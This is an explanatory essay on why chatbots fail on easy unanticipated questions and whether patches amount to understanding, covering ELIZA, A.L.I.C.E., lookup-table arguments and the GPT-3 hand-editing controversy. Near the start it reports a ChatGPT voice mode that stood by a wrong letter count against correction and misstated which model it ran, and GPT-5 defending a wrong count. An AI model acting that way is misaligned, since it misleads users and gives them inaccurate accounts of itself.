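# Why chatbots fail on inputs nobody anticipated, and whether fixing the failures amounts to understanding

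## What is a failure on an unanticipated input, and what would understanding add?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The best of these models now help settle famous problems in mathematics, but they still get some very easy questions wrong, often ones that nobody had thought to test. Engineers usually repair such a failure once people start talking about it. Critics and defenders have long argued over whether the repair gives the system some understanding of the subject or adds one more entry to a list of messages it can handle.

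One such failure spread online in September 2026. A content creator who posts as Husk asked the voice mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered three. When Husk objected, the chatbot spelled the word out correctly but answered three again. It repeated that answer however often Husk pointed to the four e's it had just read out. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, although the chatbot had said it was running GPT-6. The clip is therefore poor evidence about OpenAI's best models, but it is still a good example of the failure.

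People get plenty of easy questions wrong too. This failure is odd because the question requires only the ability to spell "seventeen" aloud and count to four. A person who got it wrong would see the mistake as soon as somebody pointed it out.

An unanticipated input is a message of a kind that neither the training data nor the developers' tests prepared the system for. Whether a message qualifies depends on how broadly "kind" is defined. Thirteen months before the clip, on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, Healy (2025) posted a conversation in which that model counted too many b's in "blueberry" and defended its count against objections. Letter counting was therefore a well-known weakness by 2026. "Seventeen" was nothing new if all letter counting is one kind of input, but it was new if every word is its own kind. The right division depends on what the model has learned, which outsiders cannot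 see directly.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often models fail on easy questions, which anecdotes can't show. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Questions in a family differ in names, word order or the layout of a picture but require the same skill. Each of 18 current models answered every question six times. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of tries. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one question, with the other three answered correctly on every try.

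These figures do not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that had already defeated at least one model on a trial panel. Misread pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The human comparison is also limited. Four people each answered one question from each family, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, but nobody answered all four questions in a family. Kelly and colleagues therefore did not test the strong intuition that a person who can answer three of the questions can also answer the fourth. Different models tend to fail the same question in a family, which is better evidence that the failures are more than careless slips. In one family about spatial reasoning, which had passed a manual check for ambiguity, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, on 78 of 108 tries. The other three questions together had 11 failures.

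### How a chatbot produces a reply

Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number, so the model does not receive letters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes on as 359, 71 and 66291. The number 66291 doesn't show that "appiness" contains two p's, so the model can only have learned that in training. This is one likely reason models count letters badly, though researchers have proposed others.

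The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which adjust each list based on the tokens before it. The list for "bat" comes out differently if "baseball" has appeared earlier. The model then calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation to choose the next one.

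The program usually picks by sampling, which means choosing at random according to the probabilities. If the correct answer, "four", has a probability of 80%, someone who asks the question four times has only about a 41% chance of getting it right every time. Sampling may be why one of Healy's students asked about "blueberry" and got the correct count. Another possible explanation is that a product such as ChatGPT can send different messages to different models.

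Some failures vary from one try to the next, while others recur nearly every time. In the figures from Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen tries on a family right (four questions, four tries each) 92.4% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have done so only about 70% of the time, since 0.978 to the sixteenth power is roughly 0.70. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, the shortfall split about evenly between questions that a model missed on all six tries and questions that it missed on only some. Asking again can correct the unstable answers but not the fixed ones.

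The probabilities come from training. First the model predicts each next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, people or programs score the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use similar methods to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate tokens before the answer. These intermediate tokens help a great deal with some failures and hardly at all with others. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the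 share of mathematical and procedural families in which every try was right rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. For families about reading images, it rose from 66.8% to 69.9%.

Finally, the system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message. Kelly and colleagues tested without one, so the products people use may behave somewhat differently.

Nobody in this process writes the reply to a particular question in advance, but a developer who knows of a bad reply can try to correct it by adding a few training examples or a line to the system prompt.

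### Common forms of failure

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of several hundred studies, sort failures by how they show themselves. Some are plain inability. Others hide behind good scores and come out only when somebody changes a detail, such as the order of the options or a character's name; the survey's term for these is robustness issues. The boundary is soft, since the authors trace many robustness issues back to weaknesses in how developers build and train the models. Four forms recur in ordinary conversation:

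- A model accepts a nonsensical question and answers as if it made sense, as happens with mathematical word problems that have no solution.
- It follows a salient cue, a prominent detail that pulls it towards a habitual answer, as when models advise walking to a car wash because the car wash is near.
- It answers a familiar question instead of the one in front of it, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition somebody has changed.
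- It loses track over many turns, with earlier information getting in the way of later corrections.

The forms overlap and are not equally common, and counting letters fits none of them well. Kelly and colleagues attributed only 8% of wrong answers to a model solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, though the share would presumably be higher on a test with fewer pictures. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied salient cues by writing 500 everyday questions, each built around a tempting wrong choice. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. Their explanation is that a model can have the relevant facts and still follow the association that was more frequent in its training text.

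### Patches, coverage and generalisation

A patch is a change that developers make, by any technical means, to correct a known failure. Coverage is the share of inputs, weighted by how often people send them, that a system handles correctly. Let *f(x)* be the fraction of all messages that consist of message *x*, and *p(x)* the probability that the system answers *x* correctly. Coverage is then the sum of *f(x)* × *p(x)* over all possible messages. A patch that turns one message from always wrong to always right adds *f(x)* to coverage, which is tiny for an unusual question. The patch may also change *p* for other messages, which can make coverage fall.

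The formula also explains how a chatbot can satisfy nearly everybody nearly all the time and still fail a curious stranger within a minute. The stranger is looking for failures, so does not pick questions in proportion to *f*.

Generalisation is correct behaviour on cases that differ from those in the training data or the patch. Coverage can rise without generalisation. Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two toy systems in *Machine understanding* that illustrate the difference. Both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a lookup table that holds a finite set of observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION calculates the distance as half of *g* times the time squared, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared.

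Suppose both systems give a wrong answer for 2.5 seconds. An engineer repairs LOOK-UP by adding a row that reads 30.6 metres. The system is now right about 2.5 seconds but no better on 2.6 seconds than before. If EQUATION was wrong because somebody had typed in a bad value for *g*, correcting that value fixes the answers for 2.5 seconds, 2.6 seconds and every other time. A tester who tries only 2.5 seconds can't tell the two repairs apart.

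Language models are neither of these things, and fixing one failure may change a model's behavior on a few other inputs, on many, or in ways no one wanted. There is some reason for pessimism. Song and colleagues report that when models pick up human-like biases in training, a fix that works in one context often fails in another.

### What people mean by "understanding"

On one imaginary test, LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%, because LOOK-UP's table holds real measurements and EQUATION's formula ignores air friction. Chen and colleagues say that which system understands falling objects better depends on the account of understanding, and that people who leave their account unstated will argue about different things. Their scheme has two core accounts and two possible extra requirements. For the dispute over patches, it is convenient to treat the two extra requirements as one, which leaves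 three senses of understanding.

In the most practical sense, understanding a subject means behaving reliably on new cases, regardless of what happens inside the system. By this standard, EQUATION does better whenever the test includes a time that is missing from the table.

Others use "understanding" to mean that the system contains an internal procedure that fits the subject. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to what it models, and supports reliable prediction. He thinks current systems often meet this standard, though in a fractured way that falls short of scientific understanding. EQUATION has such a procedure and LOOK-UP does not, regardless of their scores.

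The third sense is a grasp of meaning in some stronger way. A system might need the right history, such as a real connection between its word "strawberry" and strawberries, or experiences of its own. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room illustrates this sense. A person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to reply to Chinese messages. The replies seem fluent, but Searle holds that the person understands neither the messages nor the replies.

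Behavioural tests measure a chatbot's reliability on new inputs directly, but never completely. A test has finitely many questions, and people want to draw conclusions about all the inputs it doesn't include. Those conclusions are even less secure once developers train towards the test, because a high score may then reflect preparation for those particular questions.

A model's answers can only suggest whether it has a fitting procedure inside. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a model that Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his co-workers trained on taxi journeys in New York. The model gave usable routes for ordinary journeys, but it produced impossible ones when a request included closures and diversions. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from it contained flyovers and connections that do not exist. Researchers can also look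 inside a model more directly with a probe, a small program that they train to read information off the model's internal numbers. But the probe may learn the task itself and so find something that the model lacks. Even finding the right information does not show how the model will behave. Keller and Eisenmann cite work in which a probe on a small model separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and they point out that a model can still give a false answer when its earlier layers have encoded the truth.

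No test score can settle whether a chatbot understands in the stronger sense. Evidence about a system's history comes from its training data and its contact with the world, and there is no accepted way to measure whether it has experiences. Someone who thinks understanding requires a certain history or experiences can deny without contradiction that a chatbot understands, however many new cases it passes. There is a separate dispute about what its errors prove.

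Patches matter mostly for the chatbot's reliability and its internal procedure, and the repaired question is the least informative test of either. If ChatGPT's voice mode now finds four e's in "seventeen", that shows only that the patch worked for that question. To see what the fix changed for inputs nobody tested, it would be more useful to try "nineteenth", the n's in "seventeen", or a word Husk made up on the spot.

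## How far can a list of prepared replies carry a chatbot?

For decades, most chatbots answered from something close to a list. People wrote the replies by hand and added more when users sent messages that the list did not cover. These programs make a good starting point because anyone can read the list, count its entries and see which replies a patch changed.

### ELIZA and A.L.I.C.E.

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, and in its best-known role it imitated a psychotherapist. *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, Wallace's account of his own later and much larger chatbot, describes several of ELIZA's simple tricks. If a user typed "I need some" followed by a word such as "help", "money" or "love", ELIZA asked what it would mean to get some, copying that word into the question. The word "mother" could prompt a request to hear more about the family.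 ELIZA also swapped pronouns, so that "my boyfriend made me come here" came back as "your boyfriend made you come here". When nothing in a message matched, as with the single word "Bullies", it returned to something the user had said earlier.

Wallace counted only about 200 rules in ELIZA, but secretaries and other nontechnical staff at MIT spent hours telling it their personal problems, and one secretary was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs. ELIZA's role as a therapist probably helped, because a therapist who answers everything with a question doesn't need to know much.

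Richard Wallace began A.L.I.C.E. in 1995 in the same style and, with several hundred volunteers, built it up to about 41,000 rules, which he calls categories. Each category has a pattern, which the program compares with the user's message, and a template, from which it builds the reply. A pattern consists of words and wildcards. The usual wildcard is an asterisk, which stands for any word or series of words. One category has the pattern "I NEED HELP *" and the reply "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" That reply is passable whether the user needs help installing Linux or help with a marriage.

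A.L.I.C.E. works through a message word by word and prefers an exact word to an asterisk, so it gives a specific reply if somebody has written one and a vaguer reply otherwise. The last category it tries has only an asterisk as its pattern, which matches anything. That category's template picks at random from a list of questions, such as "What's your favorite movie?" and "How old are you?", meant to steer the user back to a subject that has prepared replies. A.L.I.C.E. therefore has a reply to every message, and its failures look like abrupt changes of subject.

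Some categories rewrote the message instead of answering it. "DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS" became "WHO IS *", and the program started matching again, so a single entry handled that phrasing for any name. The program could also remember a few things, such as the user's name or the person that "he" referred to. Even a hand-written list needed some general rules like these to be of much use.

A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing Test, in 2000 and 2001. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2001 ten judges talked for about 15 minutes each with eight programs and two people. One judge ranked A.L.I.C.E. above one of the people, but the prize was for the most human computer, and no program had ever outranked the humans overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia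 of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, questions that were not very subtle easily exposed all the programs entered in the decade before. Wallace complains that judges trying to unmask a program talk more aggressively than ordinary users do. He is probably right, and a list of common messages suits ordinary users best.

### Writing replies to what people actually say

Wallace thought people were very bad at guessing what other people would type, so he based new replies on what users actually typed, a process he named targeting. Whenever a message matched only a pattern with a wildcard, the software could save it as a "target". A person he called the botmaster then went through the targets, starting with the most common, and wrote more specific replies. The software proposed the new pattern by adding one word from the message to the old pattern. For "I need help with my marriage", it would suggest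 "I NEED HELP WITH *", and the botmaster would write a reply, skip the suggestion or delete it.

Each new category is a patch that changes the reply to messages that fit its pattern and leaves nearly all other replies alone. The botmaster can improve the answer about marriages without any risk to the answer about installing Linux. But the patch does nothing for "my marriage needs help", which says much the same thing in a different order.

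In *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 2*, Roblimo put questions from readers of the technology site Slashdot to Wallace. One reader compared his method of preparing replies to growing ivy up a wall and putting in a stake every time it strays. Wallace still thought the method was efficient. He said 50 botmasters using it would reach the goal before a rival team trying to build a machine that learns language as a child does. Learning systems have since won that race easily, though they needed far more words than any child hears.

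Wallace's case for targeting rests on Zipf's law. If you rank the words of a language by how often people use them, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. The second word is about half as common as the first, and the hundredth is about a hundredth as common. Wallace had noticed the same curve in visits to web pages, and he found a similar one in the messages people sent to A.L.I.C.E. Because a few messages make up so much of the traffic, ten thousand replies to the most common messages cover far more of it than ten thousand replies to messages somebody imagined.

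Wallace also counted words in the messages people sent to A.L.I.C.E. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words, and on average just under two different words followed each first word, with fewer choices after that. He compares these figures with the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate of 10²⁰ possible sentences of up to twenty words, which assumes about ten choices for every word. With 2,000 first words and two choices for each of the next nineteen words, there would be only about a billion twenty-word messages.

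The figure of two is probably too low, however. A word that begins only one message in a log has only one second word there, no matter how many others might have followed it. By Zipf's law, a log contains many such rare words, and they lower the average even where people had many words to choose from.

### How coverage grows with the list

For a rough calculation of how far targeting can go, suppose that people can send *V* different messages, where *V* is one billion, and that Zipf's law holds exactly. The calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of A.L.I.C.E.

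Let *H(n)* be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*n*. The message at rank *r* then makes up a share 1/(*r* × *H(V)*) of all traffic, because dividing by *H(V)* makes the shares add up to one. A list that correctly answers only the *N* most common messages covers a share *H(N)*/*H(V)* of traffic. For large *n*, *H(n)* is about ln *n* + 0.577, which is 21.3 for a billion messages and 11.2 for the 41,000 most common. A list of 41,000 replies would therefore cover about 53% of traffic.

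| Replies on the list | Share of messages covered | Chance of ten turns without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28% | about 1 in 400,000 |
| 41,000 | 53% | about 1 in 600 |
| 1 million | 68% | 2% |
| 10 million | 78% | 9% |
| 120 million | 90% | 35% |
| 800 million | 99% | 90% |

The last column is calculated as if every turn had the same, independent risk of failure. It shows why a chatbot that answers nine messages out of ten correctly can still seem hopeless to most people who talk to it for a while.

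Each tenfold increase in the list adds about 11 percentage points to the share of messages it handles, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, and 2.3 divided by 21.3 is about 0.11. A list of 41,000 replies handles less than twice as many messages as a list of 200, though it is about 200 times as long. The 41,001st reply would handle about one message in 870,000. If Wallace's 50 botmasters each wrote a reply a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, they would need twenty years to write 120 million. With that list, about two out of three ten-turn conversations would still contain a failure.

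These percentages depend heavily on *V*, which nobody knows. With a million possible messages, 41,000 replies would cover 78% of traffic, and with a trillion they would cover 40%. Wildcards also complicate the estimate, since one category can match a huge number of messages. But matching a message is easier than answering it correctly, as the catch-all category shows. Whatever the exact figures, coverage grows slowly as long as frequency falls off roughly as Zipf's law describes.

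Without guessing *V*, an operator can estimate the probability that the next message will be one the log does not contain. The estimate is the number of messages that occur exactly once in the log divided by the total number logged. If 30,000 of 100,000 logged messages occurred only once, the estimate is 30%. Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

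If you take one message out of the log at random, the chance that the rest of the log does not contain it is exactly the share of messages that occurred once. The next message to arrive is in almost the same position as the one you took out, so its chance of being new is about the same.

In the illustration with a billion possible messages, the next message would be new about 44% of the time after a log of a million messages. Even after a log of a billion, it would be new about 12% of the time, because common messages repeat many times before some rare ones appear once.

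The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next message comes from the same people talking about the same things, so it doesn't cover messages about tomorrow's news or messages from a tester looking for gaps. It also depends on which messages count as the same. If "hi there" and "howdy" count as one, the share of new messages falls. For A.L.I.C.E., Wallace says only that a significant percentage of messages usually ends up at the catch-all.

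### A table of every possible conversation

Someone could reply that this shows only that the lists were too short. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block asked what would follow if a list were complete, an idea that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched in 1956. In Block's thought experiment, programmers cover every text conversation that could take place in an hour, writing down one sensible reply for each thing the judge might type at each point. To keep the replies consistent, they might always write what the fictional Aunt Bertha would have said.

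The machine stores all of this as a branching tree. When the judge types something, the machine only follows the branch labelled with exactly those words and prints the reply at the end of it. The next message continues from that point, so each reply can depend on everything said so far.

Such a machine would pass any Turing Test of up to an hour. Block held that it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in the conversation came from its programmers. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever people say. If the machine has that capacity without being intelligent, the view is false, and intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its replies.

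Block's machine works like LOOK-UP, the toy system with a table of falling times, except that every row of its table is filled in. It is a problem for anyone who thinks understanding means behaving reliably on new cases, because no case is new to the machine during its hour of conversation.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that a machine working from a list of prepared replies is conceivable, but argues that it could not pass a real Turing test because it would not fit in the universe.

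A judge hears only a few conversations, so Shieber needs a way to infer from them how the machine would do in all the conversations the judge might have had. He compares testing to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75% of a large number of darts land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half of the board is red. Similarly, if a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it replies sensibly in 75% of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than *e* to the power −*k*/16. This upper limit is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

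A machine that only looks things up needs a stored reply for every conversation it can handle, and the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at 10²⁰⁰ bits (binary digits), a deliberately generous figure, since he thinks 10¹²⁰ is more accurate. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2⁶⁷⁰ plausible texts of 670 characters, which is more than 10²⁰⁰. A text of that length has about 140 words and takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more than Shieber's estimate, the machine would run out of storage after about 800 words.

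*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) summarises a later calculation that lowers the limit to a few seconds. It also accounts for the constraints that space and time place on how much information a machine can communicate.

The weak point is the random choice of conversations, because real users do not pick evenly from everything they could say. Most start with some version of "hello", and Wallace built A.L.I.C.E. on that fact. A list of common messages will do much better with ordinary users than with Shieber's randomly chosen conversations, so an hour of small talk is poor evidence that a program has more than a list. To test for more, the judge has to say things that users rarely say. Shieber makes a related point about staged demonstrations. If the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well, the audience sees a convincing conversation and learns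 nothing about the program's general abilities.

If he is right, a physical machine that passes a serious test has not simply memorised its replies, and Block's argument against the test fails. He allows that there might be some other reason to deny that the machine is intelligent.

### Shrinking the table, and filling it in

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reaches similarly enormous sizes by counting the messages a judge could send. He limits the judge to 500 characters per turn and mostly to the 10,000 most common words. That still leaves about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn, and after fifty exchanges the number of branches has more than 17,000 digits.

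An engineer would look for ways to shrink the table. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks the machine to remember it. A complete table needs one branch for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio, and each branch repeats the rest of the conversation with only the name changed. It would be much easier to store the name in a labelled slot and keep a single branch. This saves an enormous amount of space, but the machine is then no longer a table, because it follows a rule to give back whatever name the judge gave. A.L.I.C.E. had slots of this kind.

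McDermott doubts that such tricks come close to making the table manageable. He thinks that anyone who shrank it far enough would have to work out how people use grammar, meaning and the thread of a conversation, which would be serious research in artificial intelligence. This corrects the idea that a chatbot needs only "a few more tricks" to pass the Turing Test. Enough tricks, if they are general enough, amount to a program, and calling them tricks only disparages it.

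His other argument starts with a hypothetical program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to hold a conversation as she would. Programmers often speed up a program by computing some of its results in advance, and in principle they could do that here. For every possible first message, they would run the program, record its reply and save its resulting state. They would then do the same from each saved state for every possible second message, and continue until they had covered the whole hour of conversation. With every reply on file, the program's stored beliefs would no longer be needed, and the programmers could delete them, leaving only Block's table.

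The replies stay the same throughout, and McDermott finds no step at which the intelligence could have disappeared. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table. His argument doesn't cover conscious experience, and it assumes that a program can model a mind.

McDermott's argument is clever but not very convincing. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make the two ends of a process alike, since a man can go bald without any one hair making the difference. McDermott also rules out a table that human actors filled in, because it would only play back the actors' thinking. The same seems true of a table that programmers filled in by running a program, since the thinking happened while they were filling it in. Still, he shows that Block's verdict is less obvious than it seems. We picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, and the clerk may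 be the wrong part of the system to ask about.

Engineers don't have to settle this, because nobody will ever build the table. The important part of a real chatbot is the slot for Pradeep's name.

### What a finite rulebook must contain

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that a rulebook needs general rules. His main argument starts from the rulebook in Searle's Chinese Room and uses no physics beyond the fact that books are finite. Somebody outside the room can ask for the sum or product of any two whole numbers. A table of answers would need an entry for each of infinitely many pairs, so a finite book that answers all these questions must contain a method of calculation.

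Even for small numbers, using rules in place of a larger table saves a lot of space. Choi estimates that a table of the products of one-digit numbers takes about 700 bits, and a table for numbers up to a hundred takes about 70,000. Adding about 100 bits of rules to the small table, for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, gives the method that children learn at school, which works for numbers of any length.

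Choi presents this as a result about any rulebook that passes the Turing Test. That goes too far, because a person asked to multiply two 300-digit numbers will probably refuse. A.L.I.C.E. could have handled every possible addition with one category that matched "WHAT IS * PLUS *" and replied that it was hopeless at sums. In Turing's own sample conversation, the machine pauses for about thirty seconds over 34957 plus 70764 and answers 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. Wallace takes this as a sign that Turing had pretence in mind.

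The argument does hold for a book that has to give correct answers, which is what coverage measures. A test of limited length contains only finitely many questions, so strictly speaking a finite table could answer them all. The argument then rests on the size of the table instead of on an infinite number of questions. Choi counts 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but Shieber's figure of about five bits per word still leaves around 10¹⁵⁰ plausible ones.

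So a system that keeps answering correctly in open-ended conversation, including on messages that nobody prepared it for, must compress, using a manageable number of rules in place of an unmanageable number of entries. That applies to language models too. Choi gives their size as roughly 10¹² internal numbers, a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵⁰. They may also hold many memorised answers, much as people know seven times eight by heart, but they cannot be working from a complete list. The size argument does not explain how training gives a neural network its rules.

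We can also conclude very little from the argument about whether the rules are any good. ELIZA's rule for "I need some" is one line long and applies to an unlimited number of messages, but it contains nothing about needing things. Even a perfect rule may differ from the one people use. For example, computers typically add in binary and most people add in decimal, but both get the right sum.

Most rules for conversation are imperfect. A chatbot, like the taxi model with its imaginary flyovers, can handle a huge range of unanticipated inputs and then fail on an easy one where its rule differs from the correct one. Nobody can tell from the outside where it will fail.

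Choi does not equate compression with understanding. For him, a system "knows" a subject if its description stays the same size while the number of different answers it can produce grows without limit. He uses "understanding" to mean building and changing the rules that produce the answers, and leaves that to future work. His measure does not require the answers to be right, so a system that used a fixed set of rules to produce endlessly varied but wrong answers could score as highly as one that got them right. He would call such a system a powerful but badly calibrated generaliser.

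## Were GPT-3's bad answers corrected by hand?

In March 2022 Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, suspected that people were writing answers for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, much as botmasters had for A.L.I.C.E. GPT-3 now gave sensible answers to questions it had answered absurdly in January, and some answers had improved overnight. Smith soon accepted that he was wrong about the cause. But most people who check whether a chatbot still makes a mistake rely on the same kind of evidence, which is easy to misread.

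### The failures of 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which could continue a text but had not been trained as an assistant. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both of New York University, wanted to see how it would continue short stories about everyday situations. OpenAI did not give them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. Marcus and Davis presented the worst results in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review, as evidence that GPT-3 had little grasp of what words mean.

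In one story, a dining table is too wide for the doorway to the living room. GPT-3 had the hosts remove the door and cut it in half with a table saw. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3 explained that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, then wrote about the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

The full results are more mixed. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, with most stories run at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same story should get the same continuation every time. GPT-3 failed the table story at zero, but at 0.7 it gave a sensible solution, taking the table apart. It succeeded on the lemonade story at zero and failed at 0.7. The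 magazine printed only the failure in each case, though it linked to the complete list.

The authors counted 71 tests as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they designed the stories to be hard and dropped any that a game based on GPT-3 had already continued well. The tests show that GPT-3 could fail on simple situations, but not how often it did. They also show that GPT-3 could succeed on one attempt at a story and fail on another, so a later success would not prove that anything had changed.

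### Smith's questions

In *Chatbots*, Smith (2022) asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. Two of the answers were yes, one of them because "the spiral stairs curve outwards". Another was no, and the other was that it depends, followed by a question about whether he had a TV.

On 18 March Smith asked twice more, and both times GPT-3 advised against it. It also gave better endings to the stories about the table and the lemonade. Smith then made up new questions and again got poor answers, as he describes in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*. GPT-3 answered that a box was easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are much larger. Asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, it replied that there was no definitive answer.

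Smith told one of his sons that OpenAI's workers would probably fix these answers soon. The next day, GPT-3 said that the box was easier to catch because it was stationary, and recommended the match. But when Smith asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, it again said there was no definitive answer.

OpenAI's description of its models mentioned about 40 contractors who labelled data. Smith concluded that the contractors were reading the bad answers and writing better ones. His guess was reasonable because targeting worked that way for A.L.I.C.E., and a reply written for the match and the bat would not have helped with the match and the box.

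The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the claim on his blog, under a title about OpenAI "hiring an army of humans" to fix bad answers. When Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, then asked OpenAI about the claim, a spokesperson told her, "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers." Smith wrote that he had been mistaken. Gelman added a note calling his post misleading and changed its title to a neutral one about the mix of humans and algorithms in GPT-3.

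A company's denial is weak evidence by itself, but what we know about the contractors' work and the dates of OpenAI's updates supports it.

### What the contractors did

The contractors produced training data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at doing what users asked. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's Jan Leike gives the example of asking for an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old. The original GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue.

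Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers that models had generated. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score.
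3. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written an answer. The reward model scored its attempts, and OpenAI used the scores for reinforcement learning.

In the second step, a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer. If the reward model scores two answers *a* and *b*, it in effect predicts that a contractor will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives the contractors' actual choices the highest probability it can.

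The contractors wrote thousands of answers as examples for the model to learn from. The researchers then tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, for which a stored list of 13,000 replies would have been nearly useless. Contractors preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

The models the public used in March 2022 were trained slightly differently. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that they had not gone through the third step, contrary to common belief. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned them on answers people had written and on model outputs people had given top marks. This makes Smith's guess a little less wrong, since the models learned directly from text people had written or approved. OpenAI soon expanded such work, taking on roughly 1,000 contractors in six months,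 most to label data and the rest to write programming examples, according to Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023).

### Which model was Smith using?

OpenAI had changed its models twice since Smith's January article. On 27 January, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default for its customers. The forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* dates the release of a newer model, text-davinci-002, to 15 March. OpenAI promoted that release as a way to edit text and insert passages, so Smith had little reason to expect better answers about cats.

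A reader of Gelman's blog put Smith's questions to text-davinci-001 and the newer text-davinci-002, both at temperature zero. The older version hedged much as GPT-3 had on 18 March, while the newer one gave answers like those of 19 March. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's known faults.

Smith had apparently used one model on the first day and the other on the second. Nobody has established why, but the default model on OpenAI's test page, the Playground, may have changed in between. Another writer for Mind Matters (2022) noted that the default was text-davinci-002 by April.

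The dates are also evidence against hand-written answers. Smith made up the questions about cats and campfires on 18 March, three days after the release of text-davinci-002, so nobody could have prepared that model for them. To correct its answers by the next day, OpenAI would have had to change the model again overnight without announcing it. Other people who asked about the match and the bat that month got differently worded replies, including one saying that either would do. On 28 March Smith himself got a vague answer about using random numbers to grade students, an idea GPT-3 had firmly rejected on 19 March. An editor who had written the firm answer would be unlikely to replace it with the vague one.

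Another explanation is possible for the older stories. In a reply under *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, OpenAI said that the training data for text-davinci-002 ran to June 2021. The magazine article had been online since August 2020, so the data may have included the story about the table and the article's advice to tip it on its side or take off its legs.

### How many good answers are enough?

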